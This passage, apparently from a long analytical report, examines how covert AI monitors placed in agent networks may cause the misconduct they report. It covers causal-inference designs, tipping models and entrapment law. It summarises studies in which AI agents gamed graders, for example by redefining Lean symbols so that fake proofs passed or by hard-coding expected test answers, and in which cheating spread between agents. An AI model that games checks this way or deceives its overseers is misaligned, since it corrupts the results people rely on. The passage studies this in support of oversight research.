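Festinger's accounts conflict too. According to the 1956 book, 33 people attended the East Lansing meetings, but only eight were heavily committed and eighteen could hardly be called members. In 1957 he wrote that Martin's group of 25 to 30 people had believed completely. Both accounts involved choices about what to include, but they cannot both be right about how many people believed, which gives some support to the realist reply to *Writing Culture*.

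Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that the authors knew it. The case against the recruiting claim is strong because it rests partly on magazines that anyone could have read in 1954. The charge of deliberate deception depends more on what the authors left out, though their own notes make an innocent explanation difficult. Later studies of failed prophecies mostly contradicted the book too. In 1962, for instance, Hardyck and Braden studied a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse did not come and found no rise in recruiting.

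#### What defenders say

Riecken maintained in *Unidentified Interviewer* that the observers tried to minimise their effect on the members' beliefs and actions. The book also admitted that they probably had some effect. These statements are hard to reconcile with Riecken's notes from that night.

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs who spoke to The Debrief, offers a better defence of *When Prophecy Fails*. He finds the focus on recruiting rather narrow, and notes that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. Kelly's reply was that, by the book's own standard, only continued belief in the specific prophecy should count. *When Prophecy Fails* did not treat a Christian sect's failed prediction as a test of Christianity as a whole.

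Others defend the theory more than the study. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reposted Psychology Today article co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, cites thousands of later experiments and argues that the theory never predicted that the stronger belief would last forever. The article also calls the 1956 study's methods highly subjective. Gulyas likewise thinks the flaws do less damage to the theory than Kelly supposes. This seems right. The researchers took too large a part in the events of 1954 for those events to test cognitive dissonance, so the theory has to be judged on the experiments.

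### Why covert fieldwork is hard to check

The errors in *When Prophecy Fails* went largely uncorrected for 69 years, although critics could have found several of them earlier. A writer for Discover doubted the book partly because the group had broken up within weeks. The book used pseudonyms for members, but newspapers had covered Martin and the Laugheads, and anyone who identified them could have written to ask.

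David Rosenhan's *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973) was much harder to check. Rosenhan reported that eight people without mental illness, himself included, got into twelve American psychiatric hospitals by saying they heard voices, and then behaved normally. He said the staff never detected them and kept them for 19 days on average, although some patients suspected they were not ill. The study became a famous argument against the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis.

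Rosenhan named neither the hospitals nor the other pseudopatients. That protected them, but it left readers with only his word for what had happened. The hospitals could not check his account against their records, and staff could not dispute the description of a patient they could not identify.

Decades later, the journalist Susannah Cahalan tried to trace the participants in Rosenhan's study for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). She obtained Rosenhan's hospital record and found that he had told doctors about more than voices, including thoughts of suicide, which makes the decision to admit him look far more reasonable. She could identify only one of the other seven pseudopatients. She also found a ninth, Harry Lando, whose results Rosenhan had left out and who had found his stay helpful. Cahalan came to suspect that Rosenhan had invented some of the others, but she could not prove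 it.

Secrecy makes this kind of problem worse. Group members who know about a study can object to its results, but those studied covertly may never learn that anyone wrote about them, so the observer is often the only witness who knows what to check.

### What carries over to AI monitors

Using software as the observer could remove part of this difficulty, because an operator can record everything a monitor does. A useful log would include the monitor's instructions, every message it received and sent, and any drafts a human rejected, all with timestamps. If such a record existed for 21 December 1954, readers would not have to rely on notes to learn what Riecken said before Martin began to write.

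But Festinger's team did keep detailed notes, which Kelly could use to contradict the book. For decades, almost nobody outside the team read them. A complete log that stays with the monitor's operator would have the same weakness, so someone independent needs access to it. Even then, the log would record what the monitor did but not what the group would have done without it.

To help answer that question, a developer can sometimes run the same agents from the same starting point with and without the monitor, whereas nobody could repeat Martin's vigil without Riecken. Repeating a run requires control over the whole network, which an outside researcher usually lacks. On a live site, the other agents, their operators and the pages they read keep changing, so a second run would not be a true repeat.

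Sending in more AI monitors is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Human observers have different backgrounds and may disagree in useful ways. Marsh Ray, for instance, reported on Christmas Day that he saw no recruiting process as such, which does not fit the surge in recruiting that his employers described. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions are more likely to make the same mistake. If one misreads a joke as a plan to attack, the others may well do the same, so their agreement would add little evidence.

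Copies can also mislead the group. Martin took the arrival of Liz and Frank as independent confirmation because she didn't know they worked for the same people. If several copies of a monitor endorse a claim to protect their cover, other agents could make the same mistake, though no one has tested this with covert monitors. Running the monitors on different models would make their errors less alike, but if one operator controls them all, the group would still be counting one source several times.

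## Measuring the monitor's own effect on the network

Finding out what a network would have done without a monitor takes a comparison. Statisticians write such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes, meaning the results that would follow from each possible course of action. Take a network *j* and a fixed period, such as a week. Let *Y*ⱼ(1) be the share of its ordinary members that commit misconduct if a monitor takes part, and *Y*ⱼ(0) the share if none does. The observer effect in that network is

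*Δ*ⱼ = *Y*ⱼ(1) − *Y*ⱼ(0)

The monitor's effect is the amount of misconduct in the network with the monitor minus the amount there would have been without it. A positive value means the monitor increased misconduct, and a negative value means it reduced it. An investigator can observe only one of the two amounts for any given week, because the network either had a monitor or didn't. They have to estimate the other from other networks, other weeks or a repeat of the run, and can usually estimate only an average effect over many networks.

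The investigator also has to define the two terms. The rate should count only the acts of ordinary members, since a monitor that joins in to keep its cover would otherwise raise it. "Without a monitor" could mean that the monitor's place stays empty or that an ordinary agent fills it. The choice hardly matters on a forum with thousands of accounts, but in a team of six another agent has to do the monitor's share of the team's work. The effect also depends on how the monitor behaves. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out that the overall effect of a treatment is defined only relative to a particular rule for assigning it, so an estimate for a monitor that contacts one agent in five may be badly wrong for one that contacts every agent.

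### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Comparing the misconduct rate in the week before the monitor joined with the rate in the week after would not isolate the monitor's effect, because anything else that changed in that time would also affect the result. Agents in a network keep influencing one another, so their behavior could change over those two weeks even without the monitor.

Most experiments rely on the assumption that treating one unit doesn't affect the others' outcomes. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* uses a standard example, vaccination, where vaccinating some people may also protect unvaccinated people. Agents in a network interfere with one another all the time because they read the same messages and files.

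Agents that the monitor never contacted are not an untouched control group, since they may have heard from agents that it did contact. Effects can also carry over from one time period to the next, a case that Aronow and Samii (2013) include in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*. A monitor's posts stay on the board after it leaves, so the weeks after its departure are not a clean baseline either.

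Interference also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of agents. A sharp rise in misconduct just after a monitor arrived would be hard to attribute to chance if 100 agents acted independently. But if they copy one another, one agent's chance discovery can change how all of them behave, so the 100 agents provide little more evidence than a single observation.

Aronow and Samii handle interference with an exposure mapping, a function *f*(**z**, *θ*ᵢ) that assigns each agent to one of a few conditions. **z** lists who received the treatment, and *θ*ᵢ describes agent *i*, for instance by its links to others. For a monitor, the conditions might be "in contact with the monitor", "linked to an agent in contact" and "neither". Each agent then has one potential outcome per condition, and the investigator can compare the average outcomes. They applied the method to an anti-conflict programme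 for middle school students, which might also affect the participants' friends.

The mapping of contact between agents has to be right. If every agent could respond differently to every possible pattern of contact, no two agents would be comparable and averages across them would be meaningless. An investigator who maps the links on a message board may easily miss agents that never post there but read the same public file as the agents that do.

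### One exploit among 100 agents

A 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, reported by Paglieri and colleagues in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, shows how much one discovery can change a network with no monitor in it. Clark describes the details in *Import AI 472*, an AI newsletter, as does The Next Web in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

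To see how a large group of agents would collaborate, the researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical problems, from simple ones to unsolved conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. They had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library, to which the platform automatically added every proof that passed the grader. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit, but only the automatic grader enforced that warning.

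The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta ran into a bug in the grader. While working around it, the agent noticed that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, making an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The grader accepted the fake proofs, the platform put them in the library, and other agents browsing for good techniques worked out the trick. Over the next 27 minutes, the swarm "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

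The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Exploiters, which ignored the rule and used the trick, made up 9%. Another 5% were converts, which held back at first and then cheated. Some had seen others cheat without consequence and decided the warning was a bluff. They were also losing out, because each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof. Whistleblowers made up 24%. They refused to cheat and took steps such as warning their peers, staging a boycott or filing bug reports, which nobody read until the run was over. The remaining 62% were unaware solvers, which kept working on real proofs and never noticed the exploit.

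The misconduct rate varies widely depending on what one counts. Only 14% of the agents cheated, but their fake proofs accounted for 48% of the problems. Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 14 (37%) used it. Most agents did not know about it, so the fact that they didn't cheat is not evidence that they would have resisted the temptation.

If a monitor had joined at 12:10 and done nothing, a before-and-after comparison would have shown no fake proofs before it arrived and 34 afterwards, and attributed all 34 to the monitor. If the monitor had instead been the first to find the flaw, and had submitted a single fake proof to keep up its standing, the platform would have published that proof, and the other agents could have used the same flaw to submit the other 33.

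Even then, the monitor's effect could be smaller than 34 proofs. According to The Next Web, the same behaviour appeared in independent runs, so if prover-theta had missed the flaw, another agent would probably have found it. In that case prover-theta mostly made the cheating start earlier, and its measured effect would depend on when the count stopped.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the spread of misconduct into a first violation that arises by accident, contagion from one agent to the next, and recovery, when an agent recognises what it is doing and stops. An agent may rarely invent a harmful shortcut yet readily follow one that a peer has established. A monitor that never starts misconduct can still help it spread or hinder recovery.

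### How a monitor changes what it observes

A monitor can influence a network through its messages, what it supplies to other agents, the norms its presence suggests, and what agents later learn from its published report. No experiment has tested all of these effects with a covert monitor, but two studies from November 2026 planted agents, or agents' work, among other agents and measured what changed.

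Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how a short message from one teammate affects other agents. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents of the same model and a scripted fourth member. Every agent got a coding task in which one test contradicted the instructions, so honest code would fail it. The scripted member did one of three things, chosen at random: it admitted that it had written the expected answer into its code and added that everyone did this, reported that it had left the test failing and explained why, or posted nothing.

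With a silent peer, 62.9% of the agents cheated, compared with 66.2% with a cheating peer and 55.7% with an honest one. The rates differed widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 78.3% to 98.3% after the cheating peer's message and fell to 45.0% after the honest peer's. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and submitted its work without reading the message. The scripted peer posted only after every agent had run the tests once, and by then many agents had already written the cheat. A monitor's remark may therefore have a large effect or none, depending on whether it arrives before the other agents have decided what to do.

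Agents also picked up the peer's excuse. Among those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after the cheating peer's message, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. Many called it the norm of their team. If a monitor had posted that message, it could later have quoted these statements as evidence of the network's culture, even though its own message had prompted them.

Practical help can have more influence than encouragement. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on similar coding problems. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying who wrote it, raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. In another experiment, the agents could already see a teammate's cheat, and a chat message from the cheater endorsing it made almost no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated, against 54 of 84). An honest agent's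 warning cut the number to 18. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents (48 of 84) far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). Agents may therefore be more likely to copy a monitor's contributions if it passes for an ordinary agent.

The signal about norms was the strongest influence that Vaid measured. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions the system had accepted. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Agents in the Hugging Face attack also followed their peers, though according to Anderson it is not yet clear how strongly.

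A monitor can also affect the network by staying silent. Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of the other agents were cheating if the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. A monitor that keeps quiet to protect its cover may take the place of an agent that would have objected. This could matter in practice, since nearly a quarter of the agents in the DeepMind swarm did object.

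Even the direction of such effects is hard to predict. Ozer and colleagues told half their teams that a human auditor would read the team chat, and expected this to reduce forbidden posts by agents about their own tasks. Instead, the share of agents that made such posts roughly doubled, from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the posts in the experiment reported a broken test, so some agents may have been trying to reach the auditor.

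A published report can affect later networks. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them still cheated. A report that prints a working exploit and condemns it might have a similar effect. Vaid also let fresh agents take over with only an earlier agent's written notes. They cheated in 39% of cases if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and in 32% if it had not, a much smaller gap than when the same agent continued. This gives some reason to think that agents would learn less from a report without usable code. Nobody has tested this with real reports, but the agents on Tencent Cloud appear to have read one about themselves. The formula for *Δ*ⱼ omits this effect because it occurs in networks that the monitor never joined. The effect can also raise the baseline in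 the next study.

### Whether a few monitors can tip a network

If one participant can shift a norm, several might overturn it. Researchers study this using committed minorities, small groups whose members always promote the same option.

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) used a simple mathematical model. Each agent holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step a random speaker voices an opinion that it holds to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents drop the other one, and if not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a fraction *p*, who are committed to A. In a very large population, the share holding only B changes at the rate

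d*n*_B/d*t* = −*n*_A*n*_B + *n*_AB² + *n*_AB*n*_B − *p* *n*_B

The first and last terms are losses from B-holders hearing A from ordinary agents and from committed ones, respectively. The middle terms are net gains from agents that held both opinions and settled on B. If *p* is below about 10%, B keeps the support of at least 65% of the population. Above that point, B collapses. In a finite population of *N* agents, A always wins eventually, but the time it takes grows exponentially with *N* below the threshold and only as the logarithm of *N* above it. So a few extra committed agents can quickly bring about a change that would otherwise practically never happen. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold in such models ranges from 10% to 40% when agents differ in how committed they are.

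Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups. Members met in random pairs and earned money if both typed the same name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates joined and kept using a different one. In groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other members on average were using the new name by the end. In groups with 25% or more, between 72% and 100% adopted it. In one pair of groups, most members adopted the new name only in the group that had one more confederate.

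Language models gave far less regular results. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents played a similar game with letters as names. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% of a Llama 3 population (one agent out of 48) to 67% of a Llama 2 population. It depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with, because each population drifted towards some letters more than others. Populations of Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A monitor that joined just then would have seemed to cause the change.

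A threshold such as 25% is not a safe estimate for a network of agents that might misbehave. Centola and colleagues warn that it is not universal, and in their model the threshold rises as people remember more past rounds. In other models, the threshold shifts with who meets whom (*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, 2026) or ranges from a small minority to almost half the population (*Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast*, 2026). Population size hardly mattered in the model by Centola and colleagues, but *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that it did for language models.

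Naming games and cheating also differ in their incentives. In a naming game, both names are equally good and players gain only by matching, while cheating breaks a rule and can benefit an agent even if no others cheat. In Vaid's networks, one planted cheater among 256 agents (0.4%) was enough to start cheating spreading. Yet on a second problem, ordinary agents didn't cheat in any of their 3,055 submissions. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of cooperation games, four Claude agents kept cooperation at 99.5% despite one agent from a model prone to defect. Groups with two defectors and nobody to enforce the rules did worse.

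A covert monitor is also an unusual kind of minority because it usually goes along with the group, so adding more monitors may strengthen the existing norm rather than overturn it. Self-reinforcing misconduct raises further problems of escalation. In either case, investigators have to estimate a monitor's effect on the kind of network they want to watch.

### Splitting an observed rate

In an invented example, an investigator has 40 similar networks with 50 ordinary members each and places a monitor in 20 of them at random. Over a week, 14% of the members commit misconduct in the networks with a monitor and 8% in those without. The estimated observer effect is 14 − 8 = 6 percentage points, so the monitors account for about 43% (6/14) of the misconduct they reported, and the rest would have happened anyway.

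Now suppose that each monitor contacted 10 of the 50 members, chosen at random.

| Members of a network with a monitor | Number | Misconduct rate | Excess over 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted by the monitor | 10 | 30% | 22 points |
| Not contacted | 40 | 10% | 2 points |
| All ordinary members | 50 | 14% | 6 points |

These numbers illustrate four effects that Hudgens and Halloran defined in 2008 and that *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarises. The direct effect of contact, with everyone else's treatment held fixed, is 30 − 10 = 20 points. The indirect effect, on members the monitor did not contact, is 10 − 8 = 2 points. The total effect on a contacted member is the sum of these, 22 points. The overall effect, averaged over the whole network, is 6 points. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) notes that without interference, the indirect effect would be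 zero and the direct and total effects would be equal.

An investigator who saw only one monitored network would probably use the members who had no contact with the monitor as the baseline. The investigator would then attribute 2 of the 7 cases of misconduct to the monitor (20 percentage points for each of 10 members). The correct number is 3, because the monitor also affected the baseline members.

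The split is an average and a net figure, since a monitor might push some agents into misconduct and deter others. At one extreme, it caused 6 points of misconduct and prevented none. At the other, it prevented all 8 points that would have occurred anyway and caused all 14 that did occur. The rates alone don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth, or which agents would have behaved well without the monitor.

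The estimate is also less certain than it would be with 2,000 independent agents. If the agents all acted independently, the 95% confidence interval for the 6 points would run from about 3.3 to 8.7. But if members of the same network had a modest correlation of 0.1, each network of 50 would provide about as much information as 8 or 9 independent agents, and the interval would widen to between −0.6 and 12.6. The investigator could then no longer rule out that the monitors had no effect.

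The same subtraction works on real data. For DeepSeek, the cheater's message accounted for 20 of 98.3 points, about a fifth of the cheating an observer would have seen. For gpt-4.1 in Vaid's study, one accepted cheat accounted for 77 of 86 points, or 90%. For Claude the difference was zero. Evidently, anywhere from almost none to all of the observed cheating can be spontaneous, so a monitor's report of a high misconduct rate means little until someone has estimated how much of the misconduct was spontaneous.

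### Designs for estimating the split

Random insertion is the most direct design. The investigator randomly chooses which networks get a monitor, as in the example, so that the two groups differ only by chance. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) describes a two-stage version. In the first stage, the investigator assigns each network a share of members for the monitor to contact, such as none, a fifth or half. In the second, the investigator picks those members at random. This lets the investigator estimate the spillover as well as the overall effect. Such an experiment need not cost much in a laboratory, since the main run by Ozer and colleagues cost about $51 in model fees.

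The design needs many networks that don't affect one another. Outside a laboratory there may be only one German wiki, and agents on separate boards may read the same web pages. The most secretive networks may also refuse the monitor, and the estimate then covers only those that let it in. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty also assumes that only the number of treated members matters, not which ones are treated. That is doubtful when one agent coordinates the team and another just reads the board.

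An inert control monitor helps to separate a monitor's conduct from its mere presence. Some networks get an active monitor, and others get one that joins but does nothing, like the silent peer in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues. The comparison captures only part of the observer effect:

active − none = (active − inert) + (inert − none)

The second part is zero only if the inert monitor has no influence. Ozer and colleagues found that agents with a silent peer cheated about as often as the same models working alone, which is encouraging. But Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated when they could see six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. A monitor that hands in honest work and says nothing may still show the others that honest work fails. The study therefore needs a third set of networks with no monitor. In a small team, where every member has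 a job, an inert monitor may be impossible.

With staggered entry, every network eventually gets a monitor, but the investigator chooses the start dates at random. Networks still waiting for a monitor serve as controls for those that have one, so the effects of an event that hits all the networks at once, such as a new version of the model, are less likely to be mistaken for the monitor's. This design is practical for an operator that wants a monitor in every network but cannot start them all together.

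The networks still waiting for a monitor have to stay unaffected by it, however. If agents move between networks, keep memories or read an early report, the monitor can influence a network before entering it. Each network also has to change slowly enough for a comparison by entry date to detect the change. In the DeepMind swarm, the honest phase lasted 57 minutes and the exploit then needed only 27, so weekly entry dates would have missed the whole episode. If the operator sends monitors first to the networks that look worst, the comparison no longer shows what the monitors caused.

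Replay comes closest to the definition of *Δ*ⱼ because it reruns the same network without the monitor. The developer can leave the monitor's place empty, fill it with an ordinary agent, or try both.

A single replay proves very little. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and *Indirect tipping* found that populations of such agents can be highly sensitive to small fluctuations in what members decide and whom they meet. The agents in one replay might therefore stay honest by chance. Suppose misconduct breaks out in 30% of runs without the monitor and 50% of runs with it. By a standard calculation, the developer would need about 90 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

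Replay also requires control over the whole network, so it can't be used at most live sites. Simulating the parts that belong to others may again lead agents to suspect a test, and replaying an attack against the real target is unacceptable.

An outside researcher with one live network cannot use any of these designs in full, but can still choose at random which agents the monitor contacts, record the choice beforehand, and compare those agents with the rest. In the invented example, the researcher would find 20 of the 22 points of excess misconduct among contacted agents. The comparison gives a lower bound on the effect of contact only if any spillover to uncontacted agents runs in the same direction. If the contacted agents misbehave but warn the others off, the comparison exaggerates the monitor's effect.

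## Entrapment law: how courts decide whether an operation caused the offence

Entrapment means causing someone to commit an offence, by means the law treats as improper, in order to prosecute them. An investigator with enough agent networks can estimate how much misconduct a monitor causes on average, but a criminal court has to decide about one defendant and can't observe what that person would have done without the undercover officer. Courts therefore rely on evidence of how ready the defendant was to commit the offence before the police got involved, and of how the police behaved. Legal systems differ mainly in how much weight they give to each.

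In law, predisposition is a person's readiness to commit the offence before any inducement. In this report, inducement means anything an undercover agent does that makes the offence more likely, including a simple offer. Courts usually mean something stronger, such as pressure, repeated requests or an appeal to sympathy.

### Whether the defendant was ready

The US Supreme Court first recognised the entrapment defence in Sorrells v. United States (1932). During Prohibition, a government agent posing as a tourist asked Sorrells for liquor, and Sorrells refused. The two men had served in the same army division in the First World War, and after more talk about the war and more requests, Sorrells went out and got half a gallon of whiskey. The trial judge wouldn't let the jury consider entrapment. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that Congress could not have meant the law to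 punish otherwise innocent people whom officials had lured into breaking it.

In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for drug addiction, and asked him for help getting drugs. Sherman seemed reluctant, but the informer kept asking until he gave in. The prosecution pointed to Sherman's two earlier drug convictions, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought they were too old to show that he was ready to sell when the informer approached him. It ruled that this was entrapment as a matter of law, meaning no reasonable jury could have found otherwise.

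If the defendant was already willing to commit the crime, however, the government may help a great deal. In United States v. Russell (1973), an undercover agent supplied a hard-to-get chemical essential for making methamphetamine. Russell admitted that a jury could find him predisposed, but argued that the agent's part in the crime should bar the prosecution. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the defence protects people whom the government has turned into offenders, and does not give judges a general veto over police methods.

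A jury can consider entrapment only if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases*. Once the defendant has shown inducement, the prosecution must prove predisposition beyond reasonable doubt. Proving when the predisposition began is the hard part, and the Supreme Court split over this in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992).

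In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines from a bookstore. They contained photographs of nude boys, which he said he had not expected. Receiving them was legal at the time, but Congress changed the law in May. That month, postal inspectors found his name on the bookstore's mailing list.

From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson as five invented organisations and a pen pal. They sent questionnaires about his sexual interests, and the pen pal used "mirroring", claiming to share whatever interests Jacobson expressed. Several letters described restrictions on sexual material as censorship that people ought to resist. After 26 months the agencies offered him illegal material through two invented companies in turn, and he ordered from both. The first order never arrived. Inspectors arrested him after delivering the second, and a search of his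 home found only the two original magazines and what the government had sent.

The government did not dispute that it had induced the crime, so the only issue was whether Jacobson was predisposed to commit it. Five justices agreed that he was predisposed by the time he placed the order in May 1987, but held that the government had not proved that this predisposition was independent of its own letters. His legal purchase of a magazine in 1984 did little to show that he would have bought one illegally, because most people obey even laws they disagree with.

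Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that Jacobson had received only two offers, accepted both and asked to buy more. The earlier letters had not suggested doing anything illegal, and he could have thrown them away. She thought the Court should have assessed his predisposition at the moment the government first suggested the crime. If the Court assessed it at first contact instead, a bribe-taker could claim that hearing how much money was available had made him want to take it.

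The majority and the dissent disagreed about when to measure the defendant's predisposition. The majority measured it before the first letter, and the dissent before the first offer. The majority's choice seems better where early contact could plausibly change what a person wants, as two years of letters about censorship could. It also gives more weight to that early contact, which investigators may think of as mere preparation. Courts would assess a covert monitor that chats for weeks before offering anything quite differently under the two rules.

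*Jacobson* does little to protect people who accept quickly. The majority said that if the agents had simply made the offer and Jacobson had promptly accepted, he probably could not have put entrapment to the jury. A court that reasons this way treats quick acceptance as proof of readiness, although the person may have accepted quickly because the offer was unusually good.

### Whether the police behaved acceptably

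Some American judges have wanted to decide entrapment by examining the operation rather than the defendant's character. Lawyers call this the objective test, and the test of predisposition the subjective test. Justice Roberts argued for the objective test in *Sorrells*, as Justice Frankfurter later did in *Sherman*. Frankfurter thought a judge should ask whether the police had fallen below the standards people expect of government, whatever the defendant's record. Chan Robles, an online law library, lists separate opinions supporting the objective test in four Supreme Court cases from 1932 to 1976, but the test never won a majority of the Court.

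The Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute published in 1962, counts persuasion as entrapment if it creates a substantial risk that people who were not ready to commit the offence will commit it. In People v. Barraza (1979), California's highest court asked whether the police conduct was likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to offend. Both tests concern the effect of a method on a group of people, which someone could in principle measure, but in practice judges and juries estimate it from experience.

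Federal defendants who were predisposed can still argue that a conviction would violate their constitutional right to due process. In Russell, the Supreme Court said that government conduct might someday be so outrageous that due process would bar a conviction. The defendant in Hampton v. United States (1976) said that a government informant had supplied the heroin he sold to government agents. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to three. Three of the five would have ruled out the due-process argument for any predisposed defendant, but the other two refused to go that far, so the argument survived.

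Courts have rarely accepted the defence that the government's conduct was so outrageous that prosecution would violate due process. In United States v. Cromitie (2013), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of four men in a plot to bomb synagogues and shoot down military aircraft. An FBI informant had offered Cromitie $250,000, and the FBI had supplied fake weapons, but the court did not find this outrageous enough to bar the prosecution. On entrapment, two of the three judges thought a jury could infer predisposition from what Cromitie had said to the informant early on, while the third thought the evidence was too weak. So even a very active operation can pass the due-process test, and the result then depends on predisposition.

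### An unexceptional opportunity: England

English courts long treated entrapment as little more than a reason for a lighter sentence. In R v Sang (1980), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, confirmed that entrapment was not a defence.

The law had changed considerably by the time of the House of Lords' *R v Looseley* (2001). Lord Nicholls began with the principle that the state must not lure people into crime and then prosecute them for it. But officers who only watch can't catch people who deal in private with willing customers. In an earlier case he approved of, plain-clothes officers got into a taxi outside the area where its driver was licensed to work, and he drove them. The officers had behaved like any other passengers. Lord Nicholls contrasted this with an officer who badgers a vulnerable addict for drugs and keeps offering more money until the addict gives in.

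As a guide, he asked whether the police did no more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime. The Lords applied this to two appeals. As Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers* recounts, an officer contacted Looseley, agreed a price and bought heroin from him three times. The Lords upheld his conviction. In the other appeal, undercover officers sold a man cheap cigarettes and repeatedly asked him for heroin, although he told them he wasn't involved with it. He eventually got them some. The trial judge stopped that case, and the Lords agreed.

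What counts as "unexceptional" depends on context, since a price that is normal for a dealer could be irresistible to someone in debt. 25 Bedford Row's *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process* lists circumstances that the Lords considered relevant: the type of offence, the reason for the operation, how far the police took part, and the defendant's vulnerability and any criminal record. Reasonable suspicion helps show good faith, and it can concern a place, such as a particular pub, rather than a person. Lord Nicholls even accepted random testing where it is the only practical way to police a trade.

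If the police entrapped the defendant, the usual remedy is a stay, an order that permanently stops the prosecution. Lord Hoffmann explained that the issue is whether the state should have brought the case at all, not whether the defendant committed the offence. Excluding the officers' evidence would therefore not address the issue. The rule does not normally cover entrapment by private people, though in R v TL (2018) the Court of Appeal accepted that sufficiently gross misconduct by a private person could also justify a stay.

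The English Court of Appeal's *Ali Syed, R. v* (2018) concerns an operation that took place mostly on a messaging service. Between April and September 2016, Haroon Syed exchanged messages with "Abu Yusuf", a role played by Security Service officers. In the first conversation that the prosecution relied on, Syed asked whether "Abu Yusuf" could get "the gear". He later asked for a machine gun, a suicide vest and a bomb, and applied for a loan to pay for the bomb. He also searched for crowded places in London as targets, none of which the officers had suggested.

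Syed's lawyers said that three other people had groomed him online first, and that the prosecution had shown nothing from before 13 April. The trial judge thought Syed had to prove this, and Syed had not given evidence. Syed had been "in the driving seat" in the messages the judge did have, and his conviction stood.

Based on those messages, the judge seems right about who was pushing. The burden of proof matters more for the missing period. In England, a defendant who can't show what happened before the record begins will probably fail, whereas an American prosecutor has to prove that the defendant was predisposed before the government's first contact. A gap at the start of a log therefore hurts the defence in England and the prosecution in the United States.

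### Reasonable suspicion and online spaces: Canada

Canada has the most detailed rules about when police may make an offer. They come from R. v. Mack (1988). Mack, a former drug user, turned down an informer's requests for drugs for about six months, and the informer's persistence included what Mack took as a threat. Mack finally obtained cocaine after an undercover officer showed him a large sum of cash. The Supreme Court of Canada stayed the case and held that police can entrap someone in two ways:

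- They offer an opportunity to commit an offence without reasonable suspicion that the person is already involved in crime, and without a bona fide inquiry.
- They have reasonable suspicion or are conducting a bona fide inquiry, but go beyond an offer and induce the offence.

Reasonable suspicion requires a reasonable possibility of crime, not a probability, but it must rest on objective facts, not a hunch. A bona fide inquiry lets police make the offer to people they do not individually suspect, as long as those people are associated with a sufficiently precise space where police reasonably suspect crime is happening. The police must also genuinely be trying to investigate and repress that crime. In R. v. Barnes (1991), the space was six blocks of a Vancouver shopping area known for drug dealing.

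These rules exist to prevent what Canadian judges call random virtue-testing, where police test whether people with no apparent link to crime will give in to temptation. In Canada, defendants have to prove entrapment on the balance of probabilities, while in the United States the burden falls on the government, as *Online Entrapment* (2023) notes. Canadian judges decide the issue only after a finding of guilt, and the only remedy is a stay of proceedings.

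#### Two phone calls

The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Ahmad* (2020) shows that a finding of entrapment can depend on the order of a conversation. In two separate investigations, police had an unconfirmed tip that someone was selling drugs from a particular phone number, and an officer called the number.

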